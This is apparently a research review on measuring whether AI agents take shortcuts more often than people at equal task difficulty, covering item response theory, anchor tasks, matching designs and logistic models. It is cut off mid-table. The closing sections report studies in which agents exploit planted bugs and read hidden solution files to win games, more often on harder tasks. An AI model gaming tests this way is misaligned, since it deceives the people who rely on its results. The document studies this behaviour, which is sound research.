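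Listing differences in item difficulty between people and language models is not enough to test for differential item functioning (DIF). *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares how hard survey items were for the two groups on an anchored scale, but presents the comparison as descriptive and not as a formal test of DIF.

The anchors need the same test as the other tasks, because one bad anchor can make the others appear biased too. After the mistaken shift of 0.9 logits, the four sound anchors all appear 0.4 logits easier for agents than for people, and anchor 4 appears only 1.6 logits harder. With enough data, a researcher would flag all five. The standard remedy is to remove the anchor with the largest gap, align the scales again and retest. Without anchor 4, the shift is 0.5 logits and the remaining four anchors show no gap.

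This procedure assumes that most anchors are sound. If three anchors had a difference of 0.5 and two had a difference of 2.5, it would keep the three, but the other two might be the ones that resemble the study's tasks. The researcher would need to know why the groups differ on those two.

No such test can detect DIF that affects every task equally. If all tasks were one logit harder for agents, the fitted abilities of the agents would be one logit lower. This does not harm matching, because the predicted chances of success would still be correct. It would matter if the anchors had the extra logit but the study's tasks did not, or if someone used the scale to argue that agents are less able in general.

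Small amounts of DIF are also hard to detect. Detecting half a logit of DIF with 80% power takes roughly 250 people and 250 agents, even if workers have about a 50% chance of success on the task. Most studies will have far fewer, so they should allow for undetected DIF of that size.

### What to do with a task that fails

The first step is to check the task for a defect. Agents may lack a file that people have, or the instructions may refer to a button that the agents' tools can't reach. If there is a defect, the researcher can fix it and collect new results. If not, there are three options.

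Dropping the task is simplest, and usually best if the study has plenty of anchors. But dropping every task that separates the groups would leave only the work on which people and agents are most alike. In METR's repository experiment, for example, the comment-writing issue was quick for maintainers, but every agent failed it. Excluding a task like that would improve the model's fit but hide a real difference.

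The task can also stay in the model with two difficulties, one for people and one for agents. It no longer serves as an anchor, but it still helps to estimate abilities within each group, and the researcher can use it to match workers. This works only if both groups have attempted the task often enough to estimate each difficulty.

If the tasks that fail have something in common, it makes more sense to report results by task type. METR reports a 50-fold gap between agents' time horizons for software and for computer use, which at a slope of 0.86 is 0.86 × ln 50 = 3.4 logits. It would be better to give computer-use tasks their own anchors, and each worker a separate ability for them, than to force both kinds of work onto one scale.

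### Whether people and agents share an ability

Some researchers doubt that a common scale makes sense. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. It compares the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

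They see two separate problems. Test developers estimate a question's properties from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and those properties may not hold for language models. The trait itself may not exist in language models either, or may work differently. A valid comparison requires *measurement invariance*, which they define as

$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. The formula means that people and models with the same amount of the trait should give the same answers equally often. DIF occurs when this condition fails on a single task.

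Personality tests provide the clearest evidence for the objection. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study that gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the five-trait structure that researchers find in people. Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to tests of skill. They note that rankings of models are consistent across tasks only when the models learned from the same data, so a comparison between people and models on one task may not hold on another.

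The objection is strong against claims about general intelligence or personality, but a study of shortcuts can make a much weaker claim. Whether a program now passes its tests doesn't depend on the worker having a personality, and θ need only summarise how often a worker succeeds on similar tasks under stated conditions. Takayama and Shimizu define ability in roughly this way, as performance within a given benchmark and test procedure.

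Researchers can also run the test that Sühr and colleagues demand on a narrow set of tasks. They fit the model to some results, predict the rest, and check whether people and agents each solve about half of the tasks on which the model gives them a 50% chance. Matching doesn't require full invariance. Sühr and colleagues describe a weaker form in which each question reflects the trait equally strongly in both groups but may have a different baseline in each. In the two-parameter model, this means a task has the same discrimination for both groups but can have a different difficulty for each.

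Passing the check would support the scale only for that kind of task and those workers, and a new generation of agents would need a new check. There is also little practical experience with the approach. Takayama and Shimizu cite several studies that compare human and AI answers, but they leave joint calibration of people and language models to future work. They say it would require checks for DIF, for whether the test measures the same thing in both groups, and for dependence between related models.

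### Few agents and many tasks

A school exam may have thousands of test-takers and fifty questions, but AI evaluations usually have many more tasks than agents, which makes the tasks' difficulties hard to estimate. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (July 2026) studied this problem with a simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic task properties and abilities from six benchmarks, generated artificial results under three item response models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods. The simulation covered 18,000 conditions.

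The classical methods were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size but gave unreliable rankings and estimates of task properties when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are likely in a study of people and agents, because there are few agents and combining two groups of different ability can produce a distribution with two peaks. A model that gives each group its own average and spread avoids assuming that everyone's abilities follow one bell curve, but it can't make up for a shortage of agents.

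Running the same model again doesn't fix the shortage either. Takayama and Shimizu point out that it may reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. In their simulations, the error in estimated task difficulties fell with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Models from the same family may add less information than their number suggests, since the researchers found that models derived from Mistral's had a distinctive pattern of answers.

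*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic. It used 12 language models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and leaving out one at a time suggested that 12 were enough for stable difficulty estimates. That result applies to question-and-answer tests, not to agents' work. Stability is also a weaker requirement than precision. Even if all 12 models had about a 50% chance of success on a task, the estimate of its difficulty would have a standard error of 2/√12 = 0.58 logits. A task with an estimated 50% chance of success could then have a true chance anywhere from 24% to 76%. That may be precise enough to describe a whole benchmark, but not to match one agent with one person.

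With so few agents, some estimates don't exist. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that if a task perfectly separates stronger models from weaker ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better. The one-parameter model avoids this problem. For tasks that everyone passes or everyone fails, researchers can get a finite difficulty estimate by adding a mild assumption that extreme difficulties are unlikely. That estimate comes mostly from the assumption, so such tasks shouldn't be anchors.

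### Separating the model from the scaffold

Researchers can get more out of a small set of agents by noticing that many of them share parts. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, divide an agent's ability into one part for the language model, θₘ, and another for the scaffold, θₛ:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-(\theta_m+\theta_s)}}$$

This formula describes Krsteski and Meyer's 497 agents with 306 parameters, one for each model and each scaffold, instead of 497 separate abilities. It can also link the scales of two leaderboards that have no agent in common but share several models and scaffolds. The model and scaffold values have the usual arbitrary zero, since adding 1 to every scaffold's value and subtracting 1 from every model's leaves each agent's ability unchanged.

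Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairings of model and scaffold that were left out of the fitting data, which included each model and scaffold in other pairings. They measured how often the formula gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula scored 93%, compared with 85% for using each task's average success rate and 95% for a model given the results in advance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the scores were 92%, 84% and nearly 94%.

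These results show that the split is useful, but not that the two parts combine by addition. When the researchers replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, the score on a related test fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. They warn that the parts may stop being independent as developers train models to work with particular scaffolds. The formula doesn't work for an agent with an entirely new model or scaffold, and it leaves out agents that combine several models.

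For agents that paired known parts in a new way, the formula's initial estimate of ability was off by 0.79 logits on average. With an error of that size, a predicted 50% chance of success would really be 31% or 69%. The estimate is accurate enough for choosing which tasks to try first, but after about 40 tasks, the agent's own results mattered much more.

### Contest ratings

Programming contests offer a ready-made set of anchors, because people and agents can attempt the same new problems under the same time limit. Many contests rate their participants with a version of *Elo*, a system first designed for chess. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* covers Elo alongside item response theory, and the two are closely related. If one treats a problem as an opponent, a worker with rating R who attempts a problem with rating D has an expected chance of

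$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(D-R)/400}}$$

This is the Rasch model in different units, where one logit equals 174 rating points. A problem rated 200 points above the worker has a relative difficulty of 1.15 logits, so the worker has a 24% chance of solving it.

After each result, Elo changes the rating by K(y − p), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and K controls how fast ratings move. With K = 32, the worker gains 24 points for solving the problem and loses 8 for failing. The quantity y − p is also the slope of the Rasch model's log-likelihood with respect to ability, so each update is a small step towards the ability that best fits the results. Elo is in effect a running estimate of the Rasch model, so it suits contestants who improve over time.

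At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, the best student team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12, and Google DeepMind reported that its system solved 10. If we treat the problems as equally hard, solving 10 of 12 is compatible with a 52% to 98% chance of solving each one, or a rating 11 to 670 points above the problems' rating. Solving all 12 implies a rating at least 177 points above theirs, with no upper limit. These ranges overlap so much that one contest can't establish which of the three was strongest. Agents have improved since then, so more of them may now solve every problem.

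A rating can also hide why a contestant did well. Many contests reward speed and rank contestants against one another, so a fast agent may earn a higher rating than its chance of solving a given problem justifies. An agent's rating also applies only to the computing power it used in the contest, which may be far more than it would have in ordinary use. People who secretly use agents in online contests distort the human ratings. A researcher checking for DIF needs the results for each problem to compare how agents and people with the same rating did on it.

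Contest problems are short and self-contained, and hidden tests make shortcuts difficult, so the results are fairly good evidence of honest success on that kind of problem. They would be poor anchors for work in a large, unfamiliar codebase, where agents and people may differ because of factors that contests don't test.

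## Building matched samples of people and agents

Once a researcher can estimate how likely each worker is to solve each task honestly, they have to decide which attempts to compare. The choice depends on what they want to be equal:

| What is equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | If both groups do this work, which takes more shortcuts? | The honest chance of success on each task |
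| Overall ability | Does an agent take more shortcuts than a person who is about as capable overall? | The honest chance of success on any one task |
| The honest chance of success on each task | Do people and agents behave differently when they are equally likely to fail? | The tasks, and so the shortcuts on offer |

The usual advice is to give people and agents the same tasks. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and algorithms the same trials, or at least trials with the same main features. They wanted to compare accuracy, so a task that was harder for one side was part of the finding. Using the same tasks also suits an employer choosing between staff and an agent for a fixed set of jobs, because a shortcut harms the employer equally whatever caused it. In a study of whether agents are more inclined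 to take shortcuts, a difference in difficulty confounds the comparison, and matching people and agents on their chance of succeeding without a shortcut removes that difference.

Matching on the honest chance doesn't need a common ability scale either. Suppose an agent solves one task in half of its honest runs, and a group of similar people solves another task half the time. The two are matched, even if the researcher has no anchor tasks and doesn't know how the agent would do on the people's task. A researcher who uses item response models to estimate the chances can fit separate models for people and agents.

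### Three people, three agents and six tasks

Here are made-up honest success probabilities, in percent, for three people and three agents:

| Task | Ana | Ben | Cara | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a setting | 95 | 88 | 73 | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| Filter a log | 88 | 73 | 50 | 98 | 95 | 88 |
| Fix a date parser | 73 | 50 | 27 | 98 | 95 | 88 |
| Speed up a query | 50 | 27 | 12 | 88 | 73 | 50 |
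| Read scanned charts | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 | 5 |
| Write a GPU routine | 27 | 12 | 5 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| *Average* | 70 | 54 | 36 | 81 | 71 | 59 |

Suppose all six workers behave the same way. Each takes a shortcut half the time when their chance of succeeding honestly is below 20%, and never otherwise. A good design should show no difference between people and agents.

If everyone attempts every task, each group makes 18 attempts. Three of the people's attempts have a chance of success below 20%, so their expected shortcut rate is 1.5 ÷ 18 = 8.3%. Two of the agents' attempts have a chance that low, so their expected rate is 1 ÷ 18 = 5.6%. People therefore appear to take shortcuts one and a half times as often as agents.

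Matching on overall ability pairs Ana with Agent Y, since their average chances of success are 70% and 71%. Ana's chance of success never falls below 20%, so she takes no shortcuts. Agent Y has a 12% chance of success on the charts, so its expected shortcut rate is 0.5 ÷ 6 = 8.3%, and the agent now looks worse than Ana.

To match on the honest chance, the researcher sorts the attempts by probability and pairs each person's attempt with an agent's attempt at the same level:

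| Honest chance | 98–99% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's attempts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Agents' attempts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Matched pairs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Each side of the 12 pairs contains two attempts with a chance below 20%, so both expected rates are 8.3%. Of the three designs, only this one gives the right answer.

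A weakness of this matching is that the people and agents in a pair may be attempting different kinds of tasks. In the four pairs with a chance of success below 50%, three of the agents' attempts are at reading charts, and none of the people's are. If the chart folder contains an answer key, while the only way to cheat on the GPU routine is to tamper with a timer, agents will have easier shortcuts than people in the cases where workers are most likely to want one.

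The researcher could require both members of a pair to also attempt the same task. That leaves four pairs, all of which match Ana, the strongest person, with Agent Z, the weakest agent. None has a chance below 20%, so the researcher would see no shortcuts.

A better remedy is to build the same flaw into every task, such as a readable answer file in the same place, so that the honest work varies while the shortcut stays the same. This is easy with purpose-built tasks but impossible when a study uses a firm's real work. The researcher can then record how visible each shortcut is, how much work it saves and how likely its use is to be noticed, and pair only tasks with similar shortcuts.

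### Where the groups stop overlapping

In the example, six human attempts and six agent attempts have no match. Some are surplus. For example, three agent attempts have a 95% chance but only one human attempt, Ana's, does, so two agent attempts are left over. A researcher could keep them by counting Ana's attempt three times, but the result at that level would then depend entirely on Ana.

The four attempts with a 98–99% chance of success can't be matched to human attempts, because no person has a chance that high on any task. The data therefore don't show how people behave when they are almost certain to succeed.

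A fitted curve is an unreliable guide to how people would behave at difficulties where they weren't observed. Suppose people take shortcuts 2%, 4% and 8% of the time at relative difficulties of −2, −1 and 0 logits, and a researcher wants to compare them with agents at +3. If the rate doubles with each logit, people's rate at +3 will be 64%. If it rises in a straight line, by 3 percentage points per logit, the rate will be about 17%. Both curves fit the three observed rates to within one percentage point. An agent with a rate of 40% would look better than people under the first curve and much worse under the second, and the researcher can't tell from the data which curve is right.

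The comparison can cover only the range of task difficulty where both people and agents have made attempts, and the researcher should state that range. It could be narrow, because the strongest agents rarely fail METR's short tasks, while METR's human contractors often failed the longer ones.

Researchers can widen the overlap between people's and agents' chances of success by adding harder tasks for agents or easier ones for people. They can also lower an agent's chance with a smaller token budget, or a person's with a shorter time limit. But a tight deadline may tempt people to take shortcuts for reasons other than the risk of failing, so changing the tasks is safer than shortening the time limit.

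Real estimates rarely match exactly, so the researcher also needs a tolerance, such as 10 percentage points. Percentage points seem a better unit than logits for this purpose. Workers with a 94% and a 99% chance of success have similar amounts to gain from a shortcut that guarantees success (6 points and 1 point), but their chances are 1.8 logits apart, while 50% and 55% are only 0.2 logits apart. The researcher should set the tolerance before looking at any shortcuts, and should expect some pairs to be further apart than they look because of regression to the mean.

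### Choosing workers or assigning tasks

A researcher can get matched attempts by keeping the tasks fixed and looking for suitable workers. In the example, this would mean pairing Agent X with a person who has a 73% chance of writing the GPU routine, who might be a specialist in GPU programming.

For the charts, the researcher would need someone with a 12% chance of reading them correctly. Few such people work as analysts, and those who do may be unusually worried about their jobs. If they took many shortcuts, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their low chance of success or something else unusual about them. Choosing workers to fit the tasks makes most sense when the tasks can't change and ordinary workers already cover the range.

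Alternatively, the researcher can keep the workers and give each of them tasks near a target probability. With a target of 50%, Ana and Agent Z would speed up the query, Ben would fix the date parser, Cara would filter the log and Agent Y would write the GPU routine. Agent X has no task near 50%, so the researcher would have to add a harder task or leave Agent X out.

This approach requires an estimate of each worker's ability, which *adaptive testing* can provide with relatively few tasks. After each result, the researcher updates the estimate and picks the most informative task to give next. In the Rasch model, the information from a task is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. It is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so an easy task provides about a fifth as much information. After 25 tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(25 × 0.25) = 0.4 logits if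 the predicted chances were near 50%, and 0.9 logits if they were near 95%.

For an agent, the known abilities of its model and scaffold can supply the first estimate. When Ge and colleagues tried this on 30 agents, the first estimate was about as accurate as one based on 10 randomly chosen tasks.

Even with a standard error of 0.4 logits, a task with a predicted 50% chance of success could have a true chance anywhere from 31% to 69%. For agents, the researcher can check the prediction with honest runs of the task itself. For people, the ability test has to consist of short tasks, because nobody will do 25 four-hour tasks before the study starts.

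A single target also shows behaviour at only one level of difficulty, whereas targets of 20%, 50% and 80% would show whether behaviour changes as failure becomes more likely. An agent can attempt tasks at all three targets with no memory of the earlier ones, but a person would remember them, so it is better to give each person one flawed task and choose their target at random.

Assigning tasks seems the better way to study how workers behave, provided that the tasks contain similar shortcuts. It lets researchers study ordinary workers instead of searching for people who are unusually bad at their jobs.

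### Sampling people

Many published human baselines would be a weak basis for matching. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei, Paskov and colleagues that found widespread problems, including small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and results reported without their uncertainty.

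Researchers first have to specify which people a study is about. Cowley and colleagues note that novices, experts or a mixture can be appropriate, depending on the claim. For a claim about employees, the sample should resemble employees in skill and familiarity with the code, since METR's maintainers were many times faster than its contractors on the same issues. Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team, who may have their own ideas about how to do the task. METR used its own staff to time its shortest tasks. This probably does little harm for tasks lasting a few seconds, but it would be a serious problem in a study of shortcuts, because the team knows where the flaws are.

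Describing participants only as "experts" is too vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for the experts' specific fields, the time and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. One person's expertise can also vary from task to task. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) recruited 202 neuroscience experts with an average of 10 years' experience and had them rate their own expertise on every question. A researcher could use such ratings to group people more narrowly for each task.

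Earlier practice can give people an advantage unrelated to skill. Cowley and colleagues tested whether people could learn to recognise a type of object from one example. They used computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, and accepted only people who had never taken part in their laboratory's tasks. In a study of shortcuts, people who have seen a similar test may also know what kind of flaw to look for.

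Pay affects effort, though perhaps only slightly on short tasks. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies of people answering maths questions, some alone and some with a chatbot. In 19 of 27 comparisons, average accuracy was higher in the pilot that rewarded correct answers, but the gains were small. The researchers saw no sign of cheating. Rewarding correct answers makes both honest work and cheating more worthwhile, which is another reason to pay people the same way whether the flaw is open or closed.

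People get tired and bored during a long session, which lowers their chance of success. Cowley and colleagues made 45% of trials easy and 45% hard so that people wouldn't get discouraged, and used the remaining 10% as attention checks. The researchers paid participants about $15 an hour, based on how quickly people in a pilot had worked.

The answer key also needs checking. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answer 70% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher relying on success rates would conclude that people find this task very hard, when they may just disagree with the key.

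A worker who wrongly expects to pass has little reason to look for a shortcut. Two workers with the same chance of passing honestly can therefore feel very different pressure to cheat. Asking people to estimate that chance before they start would help separate the risk of failure from the fear of it. The question should be the same for everyone, because it may itself make people think about failing.

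Cowley and colleagues had 134 people in their final sample and collected 50 responses to each trial. Detecting rare shortcuts takes samples of about 50 people. If 10% of people would take a shortcut, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them, compared with 0.5% for a sample of 50.

### The world population as a yardstick

Any sample of people is particular to some time, place and profession. Romero and colleagues propose to measure difficulty against everyone in the world instead. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

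$$L=-\log_{B}(p)$$

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. An agent's results would then mean the same thing regardless of which people took a particular test.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p, the share of the world's population that would succeed. They give a model the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, then ask it to estimate p, allowing for age, schooling, health and so on.

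In a test of the method, five models predicted a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup, such as one country or age group. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, their predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rate.

On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 with no adjustment. Two of the models barely improved on the unadjusted rate, and the other three did worse. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

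These checks extrapolated from part of a sample to the whole sample, a much smaller step than extrapolating from school test-takers to the world population. When the models took the larger step on ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world population differed from the test-takers' results by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is expected because the test-takers were not typical of the world population, but the choice of model clearly changes the scale a great deal. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models may introduce Western assumptions into the scale.

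Even an accurate world scale would be of little use for matching workers. Suppose one person in 10,000 can fix a certain software bug, which puts it at level 4. A professional with a 40% chance of fixing it and one with a 95% chance would both be exceptional by world standards, but the first would fail far more often. A world scale could describe how unusual a study's participants are, or help compare studies that used different groups. To match a person with an agent, the researcher still needs success rates from people like that person.

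### Choosing models, scaffolds and budgets

A sample of agents also needs a definition. A firm that wants to know about the one agent it uses should test that agent with the same scaffold and budget it has at work. For a claim about agents in general, the sample should include models from several developers.

Scaffolds make this choice harder. Kwa and colleagues ran most of their models in one simple scaffold, but used different ones for o1-preview and o1, which had trouble with tools. Using one scaffold for every model makes it easier to attribute differences to the models, but running each model in the scaffold that suits it best gives a fairer picture of what people will encounter, especially as developers train models and scaffolds together.

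A scaffold can also directly affect how often an agent takes shortcuts. The simple scaffold asks the model for one command and runs it. The scaffold Kwa and colleagues used for o1 asks for six possible commands, has the model score each one twice, and runs the one with the highest score. If each proposed command independently has a 5% chance of being a shortcut, the chance that at least one of the six is a shortcut is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%. The agent takes a shortcut only if it scores highest, so this scaffold could produce many more shortcuts than the simple one, or fewer if the model gives them low scores.

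Kwa and colleagues developed their scaffolds on separate tasks to avoid tuning them to the test tasks. A study of shortcuts needs the same precaution. If researchers adjust a scaffold until the agent stops cheating on the test tasks, the agent's shortcut rate will be lower on those tasks than on new ones.

The agent's budget should be large enough to reflect normal use. A researcher who cuts it to lower the agent's chance of success to a person's level should say so, because the result will describe an agent with a smaller budget than users normally give it.

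### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand workers

Because agents are cheap to run, a study can easily end up with 50 people and 1,000 runs of one model. Those runs give a precise estimate of how often that agent takes shortcuts but very little information about other agents.

Repeated runs of one model differ because its output is partly random, but they all come from the same training. People differ in what they know and in how they feel about cheating. Ying and colleagues point out that one person's errors tend to be more alike than the errors of different people. They argue that a model of a population should represent distinct, consistent individuals rather than rely on a single set of contradictory samples. A 30% shortcut rate among people could mean that three in ten always cheat, while the same rate in 1,000 runs of one model on one task means that a single worker cheats on it 30%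 of the time.

The effect on precision can be large. Suppose the average agent takes shortcuts 30% of the time, and rates vary between agents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated average depends far more on the number of agents than on the number of runs:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 15 points |
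| 10 agents, 10 runs each | 100 | 6.6 points |
| 10 agents, 100 runs each | 1,000 | 5.0 points |

A hundred runs spread over ten agents are more informative than a thousand runs of one agent. The assumed standard deviation isn't extreme, given that Gray Swan's tests found rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. With only one agent, a researcher can't estimate how much agents vary, and a statistics program that treats the thousand runs as independent will report a standard error of about 1.5 points, which leaves out that variation.

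The choice of tasks causes a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in their agents' time horizons were strongly correlated, because a sample that happens to contain easy tasks makes every agent look better. They calculated their margins of error with a *bootstrap*, which repeats the analysis on thousands of samples redrawn at random from the data. Each time, they redrew the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs.

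To generalise to other workers, researchers should resample the people and agents too when estimating the margin of error, keeping all of each worker's attempts together. With only three agents, the margin would still be too small, so it would be more accurate to report a separate result for each agent and make no claim about agents in general.

### Equal averages and opposite strengths

Ana and Agent Y have almost the same average, but she is much better at reading charts and the agent is better at all five other tasks. Real comparisons produce such patterns. In the experiment by Cowley and colleagues, people and an image classifier sorted objects into types. They had seen five examples of some types and only one example of another. On the hard trials, their accuracy was:

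| | Type with five examples | Type with one example |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% |
| Classifier | 80% | 37% |

If a test had five objects of the familiar types for every object of the new type, people and the classifier would both average about 72%. A researcher who matched them on that average would treat them as equals. But on the new type, the classifier would fail almost two-thirds of the time and people less than a third. The classifier is small and old, and current agents would probably do far better, but any two workers with different strengths can tie in the same way.

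Kwa and colleagues saw that their contractors had to look up tools the agents could already use, but the agents seemed to handle the larger context of the code poorly. Tasks that need an obscure tool would then be relatively hard for the contractors, and tasks that depend on many connected files for the agents.

One way to deal with this is to match on average ability within each type of work. The types have to be narrow, because two "software" tasks can depend on different skills. Romero and colleagues rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, including attention, logical reasoning and volume of material, and a researcher could group tasks by the demand rated highest. But the same rating can mean different things for different demands. The team estimates that raising volume by one level cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of 32, while raising comprehension by one level cuts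 it by a factor of only 1.6.

Matching on the honest chance for each task avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't matter why a worker is likely to fail. The remaining risk is that each group's hard tasks are all of one type, as with the charts in the example. If agents fail mainly at charts and people mainly at GPU code, the researcher should look for some charts that people find hard and some code that agents find hard. If there are none, the researcher can't separate the effect of being an agent from the effect of working on charts.

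## Comparing shortcut rates at equal difficulty

Comparing matched pairs of attempts gives the average difference in shortcut rates between people and agents. That average doesn't show whether the difference grows, shrinks or reverses as tasks get harder. A *logistic model*, which predicts the odds of an event from other measurements, uses every attempt to fit a separate curve of shortcut rate against difficulty for each group. A researcher can then compare the curves at any difficulty both groups faced.

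### A model with two slopes

Let s be the chance that a worker takes a shortcut when one is available. Let G be 0 for a person and 1 for an agent, and let d be the task's relative difficulty for that worker, b − θ, which the researcher estimates from separate honest attempts. The model is

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha+\beta G+\gamma d+\delta\,Gd$$

The last term is an *interaction*, which allows difficulty to affect agents more or less than it affects people. In the following invented data, 400 workers make one attempt each:

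| | Honest chance 88% (d = −2) | Honest chance 12% (d = +2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who took a shortcut | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Agents that took a shortcut | 3 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

With only two levels of difficulty, one can fit the model by hand. The people's rates of 10% and 20% are −2.20 and −1.39 logits. That is a rise of 0.81 over 4 logits of difficulty, or 0.20 per logit, and the midpoint, where d = 0, is −1.79. The agents' rates are −3.48 and −0.20 logits, so their slope is 0.82 and their midpoint is −1.84. This gives all four coefficients:

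| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α | −1.79 | A person's log odds of taking a shortcut when the honest chance is 50%; equivalent to a 14% rate |
| β | −0.05 | The gap between agents and people at that same point |
| γ | 0.20 | The people's slope: each extra logit of difficulty multiplies their odds by 1.2 |
| δ | 0.62 | How much steeper the agents' slope is: each extra logit multiplies their odds by 2.3 |

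An honest chance of 80% corresponds to d = −1.39, and one of 20% to d = +1.39. For an agent with a 20% chance, the log odds of a shortcut are −1.84 + 0.82 × 1.39 = −0.70, which is a rate of 33%. The other predictions work the same way:

| Honest chance | People | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.2% | 4.9% | −6.3 points |
| 50% | 14.3% | 13.7% | −0.6 points |
| 20% | 18.1% | 33.1% | +15.0 points |

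The curves cross at an honest chance of about 48%. Agents take fewer than half as many shortcuts as people at 80%, and almost twice as many at 20%. β describes the gap only at 50%, so someone who looked at β alone would conclude that the groups hardly differ.

Without the interaction, the model fits the same slope to both groups and estimates a single adjusted gap of 0.65 logits. Agents would then seem to have 1.9 times people's odds of taking a shortcut at every difficulty, although on the easy tasks agents took 3 shortcuts and people took 10.

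The single gap also depends on the study's mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose each group made 900 easy attempts and 100 hard ones, with the same shortcut rates as before. The single gap would be −0.50 logits, so agents would seem to have 40% lower odds of taking a shortcut than people, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

With 400 attempts, the estimate of δ has a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.98, so the agents' curve is probably steeper. The interval for β runs from −0.78 to 0.68, so the point where the curves cross is much less certain. If workers make several attempts each, or many workers share a task, the model also needs a term for each worker and each task, or the intervals will be too narrow. Testing whether the relationship is a straight line requires at least three levels of difficulty, and preferably more.

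### Agents on harder tasks

Five recent studies offer evidence on whether agents take more shortcuts as tasks get harder. They tested only agents, and none estimated each agent's chance of succeeding without shortcuts at each level of difficulty. They can therefore suggest whether agents' shortcut rate rises with difficulty, but not how steeply it rises on the common scale.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play three games: the Tower of Hanoi, a sliding-tile puzzle, and Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. They planted a bug in each game's code and a file containing the solution, so that a program could detect any use of either. Over five levels of increasing difficulty, the tower grew from three disks to seven, the number of random moves used to scramble the tiles rose from 5 to 50, and the number of Wordle guesses allowed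 fell from six to two. Each model played every level of every game 10 times, for 750 games in total. The shortcut rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, though with 10 games per level, one game changes a rate by 10 percentage points.

Wordle helps separate two motives for taking a shortcut: avoiding failure and saving effort. In the Tower of Hanoi, seven disks take at least 127 moves, compared with 7 for three disks, so a taller tower means more work as well as a higher risk of failure. In Wordle, allowing fewer guesses makes a loss more likely but an honest game shorter. If the shortcut rate still rises with difficulty when Wordle is analyzed on its own, saving effort can't easily explain that rise.

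Comparing weak agents with strong ones cannot replace varying the difficulty. In a wider test of 12 models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 had the lowest win rates in shortcut-free play on games with a hidden solution file, at 34% and 46%, but neither ever opened the file. Grok 4.1 Fast won 66% of its shortcut-free games and opened the file in 56% of its runs.

Some agents may be worse at finding shortcuts. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 used the Wordle solution every time when Roth and colleagues told them where it was, but never when they had to look for it, even in their own home folder. A researcher who varies the task's difficulty therefore has to keep the shortcut equally easy to find.

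The benchmark by Thaman does this, since its hard variants leave the available exploits unchanged. All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard variants:

| Model | Standard | Hard | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 | – |
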